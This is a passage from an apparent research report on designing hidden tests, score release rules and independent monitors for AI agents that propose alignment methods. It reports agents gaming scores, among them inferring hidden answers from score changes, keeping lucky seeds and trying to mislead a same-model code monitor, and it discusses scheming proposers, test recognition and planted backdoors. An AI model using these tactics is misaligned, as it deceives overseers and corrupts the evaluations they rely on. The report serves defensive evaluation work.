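A proposer of training methods often has to submit a model, as the AARs did, and can't set the model's answers one by one. But a careless analyst can get a similar result without any attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 measurements. They assigned the labels at random, so no model could truly beat 50%. The analyst kept only the measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a model. It scored over 63% on the held-out set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the measurements.

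### Reporting only real improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each new score with the best so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the tester reports it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the tester repeats the old best score. An attacker who submits random lists gets the same number back almost every time, so they can't tell the slightly good lists from the slightly bad ones.

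The Ladder's guarantee holds however the proposer chooses its submissions. After k submissions on n questions, the reported best score is, with high probability, within an amount of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best. The guarantee makes three assumptions:

- The questions are independent random draws from the situations the tester cares about.
- Each proposer has only one account.
- The tester needs an accurate figure only for the best submission so far.

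The second assumption matters when several agents work together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share their findings should therefore share one Ladder.

Suppose a proposer makes 150 submissions to the Ladder on a test of 10,000 questions, with a step of 5 percentage points. Blum and Hardt's explicit bound puts the reported best score within about 15 points of the true best, with 95% probability. If the proposer had fixed all 150 methods in advance, every ordinary score would have been within about 2 points of its true value, with the same probability. On a 200-question test, the Ladder's bound is too loose to be useful.

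These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder did much better in experiments. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 questions, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle, and the ranking hardly changed, so honest competitors would have lost very little.

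The Ladder can still fail badly on a small test. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 samples with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome, and used about a third of the samples as the leaderboard set. Their attacker tried adding measurements one at a time and, in each round, kept the last one that changed the reported score. After ten rounds, the model's reported error was about 40% of the error from always guessing the average. This attack needs thousands of submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest reporting a noisier score, averaged over random resamples of the test data, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

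### A held-out set that can be reused

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure, Thresholdout, for a proposer that has its own practice data. When the proposer asks how well a model does, the tester compares the model's average score on the practice data with its average on the hidden data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the proposer gets back the practice score and learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, the proposer gets the hidden score with random noise added, and the tester deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the tester stops answering.

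A proposer that rarely overfits its practice data can therefore make many queries. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with n, the number of hidden examples, as long as the proposer overfits fewer than about n² times. The hidden examples must be independent draws from one distribution. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by no more than about four points.

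The proof is much less practical than the experiment. To guarantee an error of at most ten points with 95% confidence, for 150 queries and a budget of ten, it requires about 14 million hidden examples. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend those settings for direct use. A tester can borrow the idea of answering sparingly but shouldn't claim the guarantee for a test with a few hundred questions.

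No reporting rule can safely give accurate answers without limit. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient procedure with n hidden examples can stay accurate for more than about n³ queries if each query may depend on earlier answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which roughly matches the best efficient procedure known. If the proposer had to fix its queries in advance, the same examples could support exponentially many queries.

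In these proofs, the attacker knows the distribution the examples come from but not which examples the tester holds. It works out the examples from the tester's answers, then asks about a property for which those examples don't reflect the distribution. A proposer that knows a benchmark's name but not its questions is in a similar position.

The proofs assume that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as cryptographers widely believe. They also assume that each example has so much detail that no sample could cover most of the possibilities. The results concern the worst case, so they don't show that an ordinary proposer would find such an attack. The Ladder avoids the limit because it doesn't give an accurate score for every submission.

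### Nine agents with unlimited scores

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported what happened when AI agents could request as many scores as they liked. Their research problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student had to judge which of two chat replies was better. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

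gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A result of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, at a cost of roughly $18,000. Each had a different, deliberately vague research direction, and they could share code and findings. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, so the agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned scores.

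Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high. Results on other datasets are better evidence, because the agents hadn't developed these methods on them. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. For these tests, the researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods.

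The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. They suspect they extracted the larger model's own judgements poorly, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. The agents' methods could still work at that scale, but this result gives a developer no reason to adopt this one.

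The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- exploiting accidental patterns in the data that happened to predict the right answers
- training many copies from different random starting points, keeping the luckiest, and building on it
- using changes in the score to work out hidden answers
- obtaining answers by a route that bypassed both the teacher and the student

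Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

Limiting submissions did little to stop this unless the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. An agent that can experiment privately doesn't need many scores, since it can save its submissions for questions it can't answer by itself.

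On maths and code, shortcuts that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on separate test sets, drawn from outside the training distribution, that were meant to catch them. On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and a method could choose it without any help from the teacher. If new problems share that pattern, the shortcut will work on them too. Limiting the release of scores can't fix this, because the scores are accurate but the test doesn't distinguish the shortcut from the intended skill. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several domains and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

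### Why ordinary competitions show little overfitting

Kaggle competitions are a large natural experiment in repeated scoring. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout the contest, while a private part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of overfitting from reusing the public part. Even among the leading submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy, in contests with as many as 35,000 submissions.

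Most of the exceptions had either small test sets, one with only 90 public examples, or public and private parts that differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

Image-recognition models likewise kept almost the same ranking on new images as on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions in which public and private scores diverged, but some were chosen because the gap was unusually large, so they show that overfitting can happen but not that it is common.

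Blum and Hardt offer an explanation. If competitors check the leaderboard only to see whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. A score optimiser evaluated on a large test set may behave in much the same way, in which case a tester needn't worry much about returning its scores.

A strategic proposer that only needs to pass the screen gains a great deal from an inflated score, whereas Kaggle competitors gain little by inflating the public score because they win on the private one. Wen and colleagues saw agents use scores to infer hidden answers. Alignment tests are also much smaller than the test sets in most of these competitions. The AAR benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, which is in the range where Roelofs and colleagues found most of their exceptions.

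The Kaggle comparison also can't detect the kind of overfitting that matters most here. Its public and private examples usually come from the same source, so a method that learned the style of the data, like the AARs' prompt-injection winner, would probably do well on both. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that differences between test data and new data may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test set.

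### What scores to release

A proposer needs some feedback to do useful research. The tester can provide it generously on tests that don't count as evidence, and sparingly on those that do:

| Test | What the proposer gets back | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tests | Exact scores | Without limit |
| Hidden screening test | Pass or fail | A small number of times, fixed in advance |
| Final test | Nothing | Once |

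Suppose the proposer has ten tries, hears only whether each one passed or failed, and stops at the first pass. Statistically, those tries are no more dangerous than ten methods fixed in advance. Before each new try, the proposer has learned only that the earlier ones failed, so it could have chosen the whole sequence before it started. Dwork and colleagues make a more general version of this argument about short replies.

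Suppose a hidden test has 300 questions and a pass mark of 90%, and the proposer submits ten methods. If every method has a true score of 80% or less, the chance that at least one passes is at most 2.5%. This assumes that the questions are a random sample of the situations that matter and that the proposer learns nothing about the test except the verdicts.

The majority-vote attack would gain only about four points over so few tries, even with exact scores. Verdicts are still worth using, because a proposer that sees exact scores also learns which changes raise them, as happened in the AARs' single-benchmark searches.

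All agents should share a single limit on tries for each test. Otherwise ten agents with ten tries each could pool a hundred verdicts on a shared forum, and a new version of the proposer could get more tries while keeping its predecessor's notes. The tester should log every query, including those from people helping the proposer. Anyone who needs more detailed feedback from the hidden test can use a Ladder with a large step, but the test then no longer counts as held-out.

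When a language model can write the questions, replacing them after each round is another easy protection. Answers inferred from old scores are then useless, and a method that scored well by luck has no advantage in the next round. But the proposer keeps what it has learned about the test's format and subject, so the final test should differ from the screening test in both.

The tester should run the final test only after choosing the method. If the method fails and the developers revise it in response, they need a new final test.

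## Drawing the tests at random

Writing new hidden tests for every method is slow, so a tester may prefer to build one large pool and draw a few tests from it each time. A random draw can't catch anything the whole pool would miss, because every test in the draw is also in the pool. A tester who can run the whole pool should therefore do so. Drawing helps if the pool is too large to run in full and if shaping a method to pass each test requires the proposer to give something up, such as effort or performance elsewhere.

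### What a draw catches

Suppose a pool holds 100 tests, five of them would expose a certain flaw, and the tester draws 20. The chance that the draw misses all five is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 = 0.32

The tester therefore misses the flaw 32% of the time. To get that below 5%, the tester would have to draw 45 tests. If only one test in the pool exposes the flaw, a draw of 20 misses it 80% of the time.

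If nobody has fitted the method to the tests, 20 randomly drawn tests do no better on average than a fixed 20 that the tester picked without knowing the flaw. Drawing at random helps when the proposer can fit its method to the tests. Suppose the proposer can make the method pass 20 particular tests, and each other test independently has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw. The method always passes a fixed battery of those 20. If the tester instead draws 20 from a pool of 100 that includes them, the proposer will not have prepared for about 16 of the tests drawn, and the method passes about 19% of the time. The table shows the results if the proposer can prepare for more tests.

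| Tests the method is shaped to pass | Passes a fixed, known 20 | Passes a random 20 from 100 | Passes all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 19% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 100% | 36% | 0.5% |
| 80 | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If every bad method is shaped in this way, q (the chance that a shaped method passes) is 0.19 in the first row of the random draw. A pass then raises the chance that a method is good from 50% to at most 84%. Passing the whole pool would be far stronger evidence, but running every test rejects more good methods by accident. If good methods fail each test 1% of the time, 82% of them pass a draw of 20 and 37% pass all 100. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then about 4 for the draw and about 1,700 for the whole pool.

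The draw works even if the proposer has read all 100 tests, as long as it can't prepare for all of them. The draw therefore suits testers who have to publish their tests or can't be sure of keeping them secret.

Drawing new tests for every submission also gives a method that usually fails more chances to pass by luck. A method that passes 19% of the time has about an 88% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Testers should therefore limit the number of tries, reject a failed method for good, and treat a trivially altered copy as the same method.

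### Why an inspector has to be unpredictable

Economists and mathematicians have studied a similar problem since the arms-control debates of the 1960s. In it, an inspector has too few inspections to check everything, and someone who wants to break a rule will break it wherever the inspector isn't looking.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the simplest version, in which an individual chooses whether to comply and an inspector chooses whether to pay for an inspection. If the inspector always inspects, the individual complies and the inspections are wasted money. If the inspector then stops, the individual violates, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium both sides choose at random and some violations continue.

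How often the inspector must inspect to deter violations depends on the penalty. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the violator, and a detected one brings a fine of f. If the probability of inspection is p, a violation is worth (1 − p) − p × f on average, which falls to zero when p = 1/(1 + f). With a fine of 4, inspecting a fifth of the time is enough to deter, but without a fine the inspector would have to inspect every time.

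That is the main difficulty in applying the theory to an AI proposer. A tester can't fine it, and having a method rejected may leave it no worse off than submitting nothing. A score optimiser doesn't consider penalties at all. A scheming proposer may care that developers would stop using its work if they caught it, but it has little to lose by trying if it expects them to replace it soon anyway. The tester should rely on a random draw to detect flaws and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

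*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has m inspections to spread over n periods. The violator can watch the inspections as they happen, may violate in several periods, and keeps the gain from each undetected violation. A detected violation ends the game. In the simplest case, where detection brings no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of m periods equally likely. For a screen, the periods are the tests in the pool, so this means drawing a plain random sample. A violator who plans a single violation then escapes with probability 1 − m/n, or 80% for 20 inspections in 100 periods. A flaw that only one test exposes escapes with the same probability.

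If there is a penalty, the timing matters too. With three periods, one inspection and a penalty as large as the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first, second or third period with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last period needs more weight because a violator who waits until then knows whether the inspection is still to come, and can comply if it is. A tester who runs tests one after another should therefore not let the proposer, or the produced model, find out how many remain.

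Von Stengel also considers the case where a detected violation hurts both sides and the inspector can commit to the random schedule in advance. The inspectee then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes violate them. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), calls this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. Committing publicly to a random draw of tests can therefore deter more than drawing them without a commitment, provided the proposer has something to lose and believes the announcement.

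These models assume that an inspection in the right period always finds the violation, but few alignment tests are that reliable. In the example of the shaped method, an unprepared test missed the flaw nine times in ten, so even an ideal schedule of draws would leave many flaws undetected.

### When to say what the test will cover

Sometimes an inspector does better by announcing where the inspections will be. Lazear (2006) explains why in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, which compares exams with speed traps.

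In a simple version of the argument, the police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding over any one mile is worth $1 to a driver. If the police hide, a driver who speeds has a 10% chance of a fine on each mile. With a $20 fine, speeding costs an average of $2 a mile, so nobody speeds. If the fine is $5, the average cost is only 50 cents and everybody speeds everywhere, so the police should announce where they are, because drivers will then slow down on those 10 miles.

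For students, topics take the place of miles, and the effort of learning takes the place of what drivers lose by slowing down. Lazear concludes that examiners should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires, since these students may study nothing if any topic could come up. By the same reasoning, students who learn easily will cover more of the subject if the examiner doesn't say which topics will be tested.

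An AI proposer doesn't pay fines, but the risk of losing acceptance may be enough to deter it from shaping its method to the tests, if shaping takes effort. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 points to the proposer, a genuine repair that passes every test takes 50 points of effort, and shaping the method to pass one test takes 1. Against a fixed battery of 20 tests, shaping nets 80 points and the repair nets 50, so the proposer shapes. If the tester instead draws 20 tests at random from 100, shaping against 20 of the 100 loses about 1 point on average, shaping against all 100 nets nothing, and submitting the flawed method unshaped nets about 12 on average. The repair still nets 50, so it is now the proposer's best option, even with no penalty for failure.

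This result depends on how much shaping reduces the proposer's payoff. If the reduction is 0.2 per test, preparing for the whole pool takes away 20 and leaves a gain of 80, so drawing the tests at random changes nothing. A scheming proposer may be unwilling to repair the flaw however small the reduction, because it wants the developers to accept the flaw.

Lazear's argument is also about what people will do to pass, whereas a tester wants to learn from the result. If the tester announces the few behaviours that matter most, a weak proposer may well repair them, but passing is then weaker evidence about everything else. The tester can announce the requirement and still draw at random the situations that test it.

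### Opacity and risk

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would have to study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, recount his argument along with some modern cases. U.S. News, for example, publishes the weight its ranking gives each measure, and American law schools have responded by cutting full-time enrolment to raise their median test scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

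Ederer and colleagues model an employer who needs effort on two tasks and a worker who privately knows which one is easier for him. Pay rises in proportion to measured performance on each task, at a rate set by that task's weight. If the worker knows the weights, he concentrates on his easier task. They show that no scheme of this kind with published weights, even one that offers a choice of contracts, can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

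The employer can instead commit to tossing a fair coin after the work is done to decide which task counts for more. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads his effort, because doing well on only one task would make his pay depend heavily on the coin. Weighting the tasks more unequally strengthens this incentive but exposes the worker to more risk, which the employer has to pay him to bear. The coin toss works better than published weights in some conditions, for example if the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks. Some published scheme always does better if the worker has no private information about his preferences, if he cares too little about risk, or if the employer has too little need for balanced effort.

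The second condition is a problem for AI proposers, because an optimiser that maximises its average score isn't averse to risk. If a coin flip decides which of two tasks earns 3 points per unit of work and which earns 1, each earns 2 on average, so the optimiser works only on the task where each unit takes less effort.

A screen can avoid this problem by requiring the method to pass every test drawn, so that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose there are two areas and the tester draws one at random. A method that works in only one area passes half the time, and a method that works in both always passes. Even a proposer that is indifferent to risk should cover the second area if acceptance is worth more than twice the effort of doing so. A tester who draws tests at random should therefore set a separate pass mark for each test instead of averaging the scores.

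### Tests whose inputs the proposer can fake

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies an agent who knows the test and can secretly make a bad submission look like a good one. The agent always wants approval, but the judge wants to approve only good submissions. Faking is harder the further a submission is from what it must look like, and the designer takes this into account when choosing the test.

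If the agent loses enough by faking, the designer can separate good submissions from bad ones perfectly by setting the pass mark above the true standard. Suppose the true standard is 60 points, the pass mark is 70, and the agent gains 1 from approval but loses 0.1 for each point it fakes. A submission that deserves 59 needs 11 faked points, so the agent would lose 1.1 to gain 1 and doesn't fake. A submission that deserves 60 needs 10, so the loss exactly equals the gain, and better submissions need fewer. The agent therefore fakes the missing points for good submissions between 60 and 70. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that, in their model, the best tests have to induce it.

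If faking is easier, even the highest pass mark won't deter every bad submission. The best test then approves some bad submissions at random, because an agent with a fair chance of approval without faking has less to gain from it. If faking is easier still, the test must also reject some good submissions. When faking takes no effort, the result carries no information, and the judge must decide based on what they believed before the test.

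This fits an AI proposer better than inspection games do, because it requires only that faking take effort, not that the agent fear punishment. But the effort may be very small compared with the value of getting a method accepted, perhaps just a few thousand extra training examples. A higher pass mark also helps only if a higher score takes more effort to fake. It will do nothing against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, since such a model can score 95 as easily as 70.

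Perez-Richet and Skreta find that being able to detect faking improves the best test most when faking takes little effort. A judge who can detect faking can discount a good result in proportion to the faking behind it. If faking takes no effort, this is the only way to learn anything useful. For example, a tester might discount a score if the training data imitate the test, instead of simply raising the pass mark.

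*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models a long probation in which a bad agent sees each test before deciding whether to pay to manipulate it. In this model, the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively the employer can test at any moment. An employer who can commit in advance does best to keep the test constant throughout the probation, even when almost certain about the agent. However, an AI whose tests are drawn after it submits its method lacks this agent's advantage of seeing each test first.

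### How Volkswagen's diesels passed

Car emissions testing shows what can happen when a manufacturer knows the test for years. US regulators approved cars based largely on laboratory tests, in which a car on rollers follows a published pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on these tests. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists the affected four-cylinder diesels as model years 2009 to 2015.

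*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted installing defeat-device software in nearly half a million vehicles. The software detected when a car was being tested and switched on emissions controls that were off in regular use. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

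Drawing at random from the laboratory tests would probably not have exposed this, since the software only had to recognise that the car was in a laboratory. The evidence came from road tests that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned from West Virginia University, which drove three diesel cars carrying portable instruments. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it, so faulty instruments or unreasonable driving were unlikely explanations.

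After Volkswagen recalled the cars and claimed to have fixed them, California's regulators tested them in the laboratory. They ran one phase of the standard test repeatedly instead of following the usual sequence, and emissions climbed as the run continued. This small change to a known test was enough to expose the problem once the regulators had reason to look for it.

The EPA changed its testing within days of accusing Volkswagen. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the agency told manufacturers in a letter that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) adds that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. Officials declined to tell manufacturers what the additional tests would be. In 2017 the European Union began requiring new types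 of car to pass a road test, which measures emissions with portable instruments and limits how far they may exceed the laboratory standard.

Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the European road test than from earlier ones. Better exhaust equipment lowered the emissions, and the road test gave manufacturers a strong reason to fit it, but so did lawsuits and public anger. The road test allows only certain temperatures, routes and driving styles, so a manufacturer could still tune a car to perform well within those limits.

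The Volkswagen case is better support for testing in conditions that the manufacturer can't easily distinguish from ordinary use than for choosing tests at random. It also suggests that large penalties don't deter much when detection seems unlikely. Volkswagen eventually paid tens of billions of dollars, and an AI proposer wouldn't face a financial penalty like that.

### Where drawing makes no difference

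Random selection fails completely if one adjustment lets a method pass every test in the pool. A method that makes the model refuse almost everything, or one whose model recognises tests in general, would pass 100 tests of harmful compliance as easily as 20. This puts the proposer in the last row of the table after only one adjustment.

A pool may also contain fewer different tests than it appears to. Suppose the 100 tests fall into five families of 20, and shaping against one test covers its whole family. A proposer that prepares for one test in each of four families is then covered for 80 tests, and its flawed method passes 67% of the time. The risk is greater when a language model wrote the pool. Testers can look for families by running the pool on many models and checking which tests the same models tend to fail.

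If the families differ in size, the tester should draw at least one test from each. Suppose the five tests that expose a flaw form their own family. A plain draw of 20 tests from 100 catches the flaw 68% of the time, but a draw that includes every family always catches it. This only works if the families match the ways methods fail, and no grouping will help with a kind of failure that the pool doesn't cover. If every test is a short conversation in English, for example, no draw will show how the model behaves in Swahili or after six hours of unattended work.

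### Failures with rare triggers

Even an unlimited pool of realistic inputs can miss a failure that occurs only rarely. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000 and the tester tries 10,000 random inputs, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = 0.37

If failures occur on 1 in 10,000 inputs, the tester needs about 30,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If n independent random inputs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

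Whether that is good enough depends on how much people will use the model. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, ten million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 failures. That may be tolerable for flattery but not for sabotage. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, the tester would need about three million inputs and a grader that almost never misses a failure. If the grader catches only half the failures, the tester needs twice as many inputs.

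These calculations assume that the trigger occurs at some natural rate. A scheming proposer could choose one that never occurs by accident, such as a particular string of ten random letters. Random sampling would not find it among the roughly 141 trillion possible strings. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls how a classifier is built can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by feeding the classifier inputs. A proposer that supplies only data and a training procedure has less control, so the proof does not establish that it could plant such a backdoor in a language model.

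For natural triggers, a tester needs far fewer samples if they're drawn from situations where failures are likely. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 ordinary conversations but once in 100 conversations in which the model has access to payments, about 300 conversations with payment access give a 95% chance of finding it. The tester then has to report the failure rate as applying only to those conversations, not to ordinary use. An automated auditor that adapts its questions to the model's answers may find failures faster still, but because it doesn't choose its inputs at random, finding none doesn't give a simple upper limit on the failure rate.

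Random inputs are therefore good for estimating how often common failures occur, and targeted searches are good for finding rare ones. A tester who can run 10,000 inputs might use half for each and keep the two results separate.

### A draw that neither side can steer

A proposer that could predict the draw would prepare for the tests in it. A tester who could influence the draw might skew it in the method's favour, perhaps because the organisation is eager to use the method. In the earlier example, where a flaw escapes 32% of single draws, a tester who secretly draws up to three times and reports only a favourable result will let the flaw through 68% of the time. The tests should therefore be selected by a procedure that both sides fix beforehand, and never by asking a person or a language model to pick at random, since people and language models tend to favour some choices.

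The order of the steps matters most:

1. The tester numbers the tests, writes down the pass marks and the number to draw, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole file.
2. The proposer hands over the complete method. The tester trains the model and publishes fingerprints of the method and of the finished model.
3. Only then does anyone generate the random number that selects the tests.
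4. A program whose code both sides saw in advance turns that number into a list of tests, and the tester runs all of them.

For the random number, the tester can announce in advance that they will use a future value from a public source, such as the randomness beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes new random values at regular intervals. The announcement must specify the exact time of publication, because otherwise the tester could wait for a convenient value. Anyone can later repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same list.

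Two parties who don't trust an outside source can generate the number together. Each picks a secret random number and publishes its fingerprint. Then both reveal their numbers and add them, keeping only the last digits. The sum is unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose at random and kept the number secret. But whoever reveals last can see the result first, and may claim a technical fault if they dislike it. If the proposer refuses to reveal, the rules should count that as a failed test. If the tester refuses, the rules should substitute a number from the public source.

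Like the final test, the draw should run on a machine the proposer can't reach. The tester also needs a rule for replacing tests that break. The simplest is to have the program put the whole pool in random order, run the first 20, and replace each broken test with the next in line. Somebody who hasn't seen the model's answers should decide whether a test is broken, because a tester who wants the method to pass can easily find fault with a test it has just failed.

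## Separating the proposer from the tester

Drawing tests fairly from a pool helps little if the proposer wrote the pool or grades the answers. Someone else has to do both jobs, possibly another AI system or even a copy of the proposer. How much such a tester adds depends on what it has in common with the proposer.

### What testers can keep apart

Information is the easiest thing to separate, because access controls can keep the tester's notes and code from the proposer even if both run on the same model. But in that case the proposer can still guess the tests well by generating the tests it would use itself.

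A proposer that chooses its own tests will mostly check for problems it had in mind when it designed the method. This may partly explain why A3's repaired model looked so much better on the system's self-made test than on an outside benchmark.

A separate scorer stops the proposer from inventing a result or editing the scoring code. But if the scorer is a language model, it can still be influenced by the answers of the model it is scoring. Chen and colleagues told their cheating monitor to watch for agents that train a model to write text that manipulates an AI judge. A program that compares answers with a fixed key can't be manipulated this way, but many alignment tests have no such key.

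Incentives are harder to separate. People whose product launch depends on a pass will find reasons to excuse a bad result, and an AI tester may do the same if its developers rewarded it for agreeing with them. Developers can instead rate testers on the faults they find, as long as a third party confirms each fault, since testers would otherwise have a reason to invent them.

Separate model weights matter because copies of one model tend to fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of a model, betting in a simulated market, had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market did no better than a single copy.

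A tester from another model family makes somewhat different mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product data for online shops and measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

A separate organisation has less to lose from a failed test and can publish the result even if the developer would prefer to keep it quiet. The table shows how these separations combine in practice.

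| Arrangement | Main cost | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer tests its own method | Computing time | It checks only what it thought of, and it can tamper with the result |
| Another copy of the proposer's model, with its own files | A little more computing time | It thinks of similar tests and misses similar faults |
| A different model from the same developer | About the same | Similar training, and the same commercial interest in a pass |
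| Models from several developers | Fees, and transcripts leave the building | Strong models share many errors |
| The developer's researchers design and score the tests | Staff time | They want the method to work, and the proposer has read the same literature |
| An outside body runs tests that people designed | Staff time, secure access and delay | It has limited time and access, and the model may recognise the tests |

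Chen and colleagues put the cost of one agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, 40 hours of work on test design would cost about $160 for an agent or $6,000 for a human researcher. Developers who screen hundreds of methods a week can't pay a human to design tests for each one, but they can for the few they intend to use.

### The AAR study as a worked audit

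Chen and colleagues separated some of these things carefully and others hardly at all. The careful separations didn't depend on the agents' honesty. People chose the benchmarks, most of which came from outside research groups, so the agents couldn't pick easy tests. The separate scoring program kept the agents from inventing results, and the locked write-ups kept them from revising their claims afterwards.

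The code monitor was less independent because it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. It looked for benchmark data and rejected training data that came from the agent itself or any larger model, so that a method could not succeed by copying their abilities. Another monitor compared the code with the write-up and rejected the method if the two differed or if the write-up left out details needed to reproduce the run. Still, an agent that shares the monitor's weights can predict fairly well which excuses the monitor will accept. None of the eight known attempts to mislead the reviewer produced a leading method, but other attempts may have gone unnoticed.

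After the runs, two models searched the transcripts for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 read each transcript in chunks and rated how suspicious it looked from 1 to 5. Opus 4.8 then read the flagged transcripts in full and decided whether the agent had cheated. A case counted only if Sonnet 5 flagged it and Opus 4.8 confirmed it, so Opus 4.8 had the final say on agents built on Opus 4.8.

Requiring two models to agree reduces false accusations but misses more cheating. If each model catches 80% of the cheating and their misses are independent, both catch 64% of it and at least one catches 96%. If missed cheating is a bigger concern than false alarms, people should review anything that either model flags.

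For the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the scenarios and judged the answers. Using a different model from the proposer gives some protection against shared blind spots, but the same company trained both models. Giving one model both jobs also adds to the risk, because if it doesn't classify some behaviour as a problem, it will neither write scenarios to test for it nor mark answers down for it.

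In a third role, Sonnet 4.6 ran the four agents that wrote the literature survey, which covered how researchers measure each failure and where the usual measures go wrong. The proposers worked from notes by the same model that later audited their methods. There is no sign that this helped them, since the survey summarised published papers they could have found anyway. But the researchers could easily have avoided the overlap by using another developer's model for one of the roles.

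In the main runs, the trained models came from other developers, so the Claude judge wasn't grading another Claude model. But when Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, the proposer and the trained model were both Claude models. The judge was too, if the researchers kept the settings of the main audits.

People could also have checked the code monitor by reading a random sample of the programs it approved. If 5% of those programs broke the rules, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

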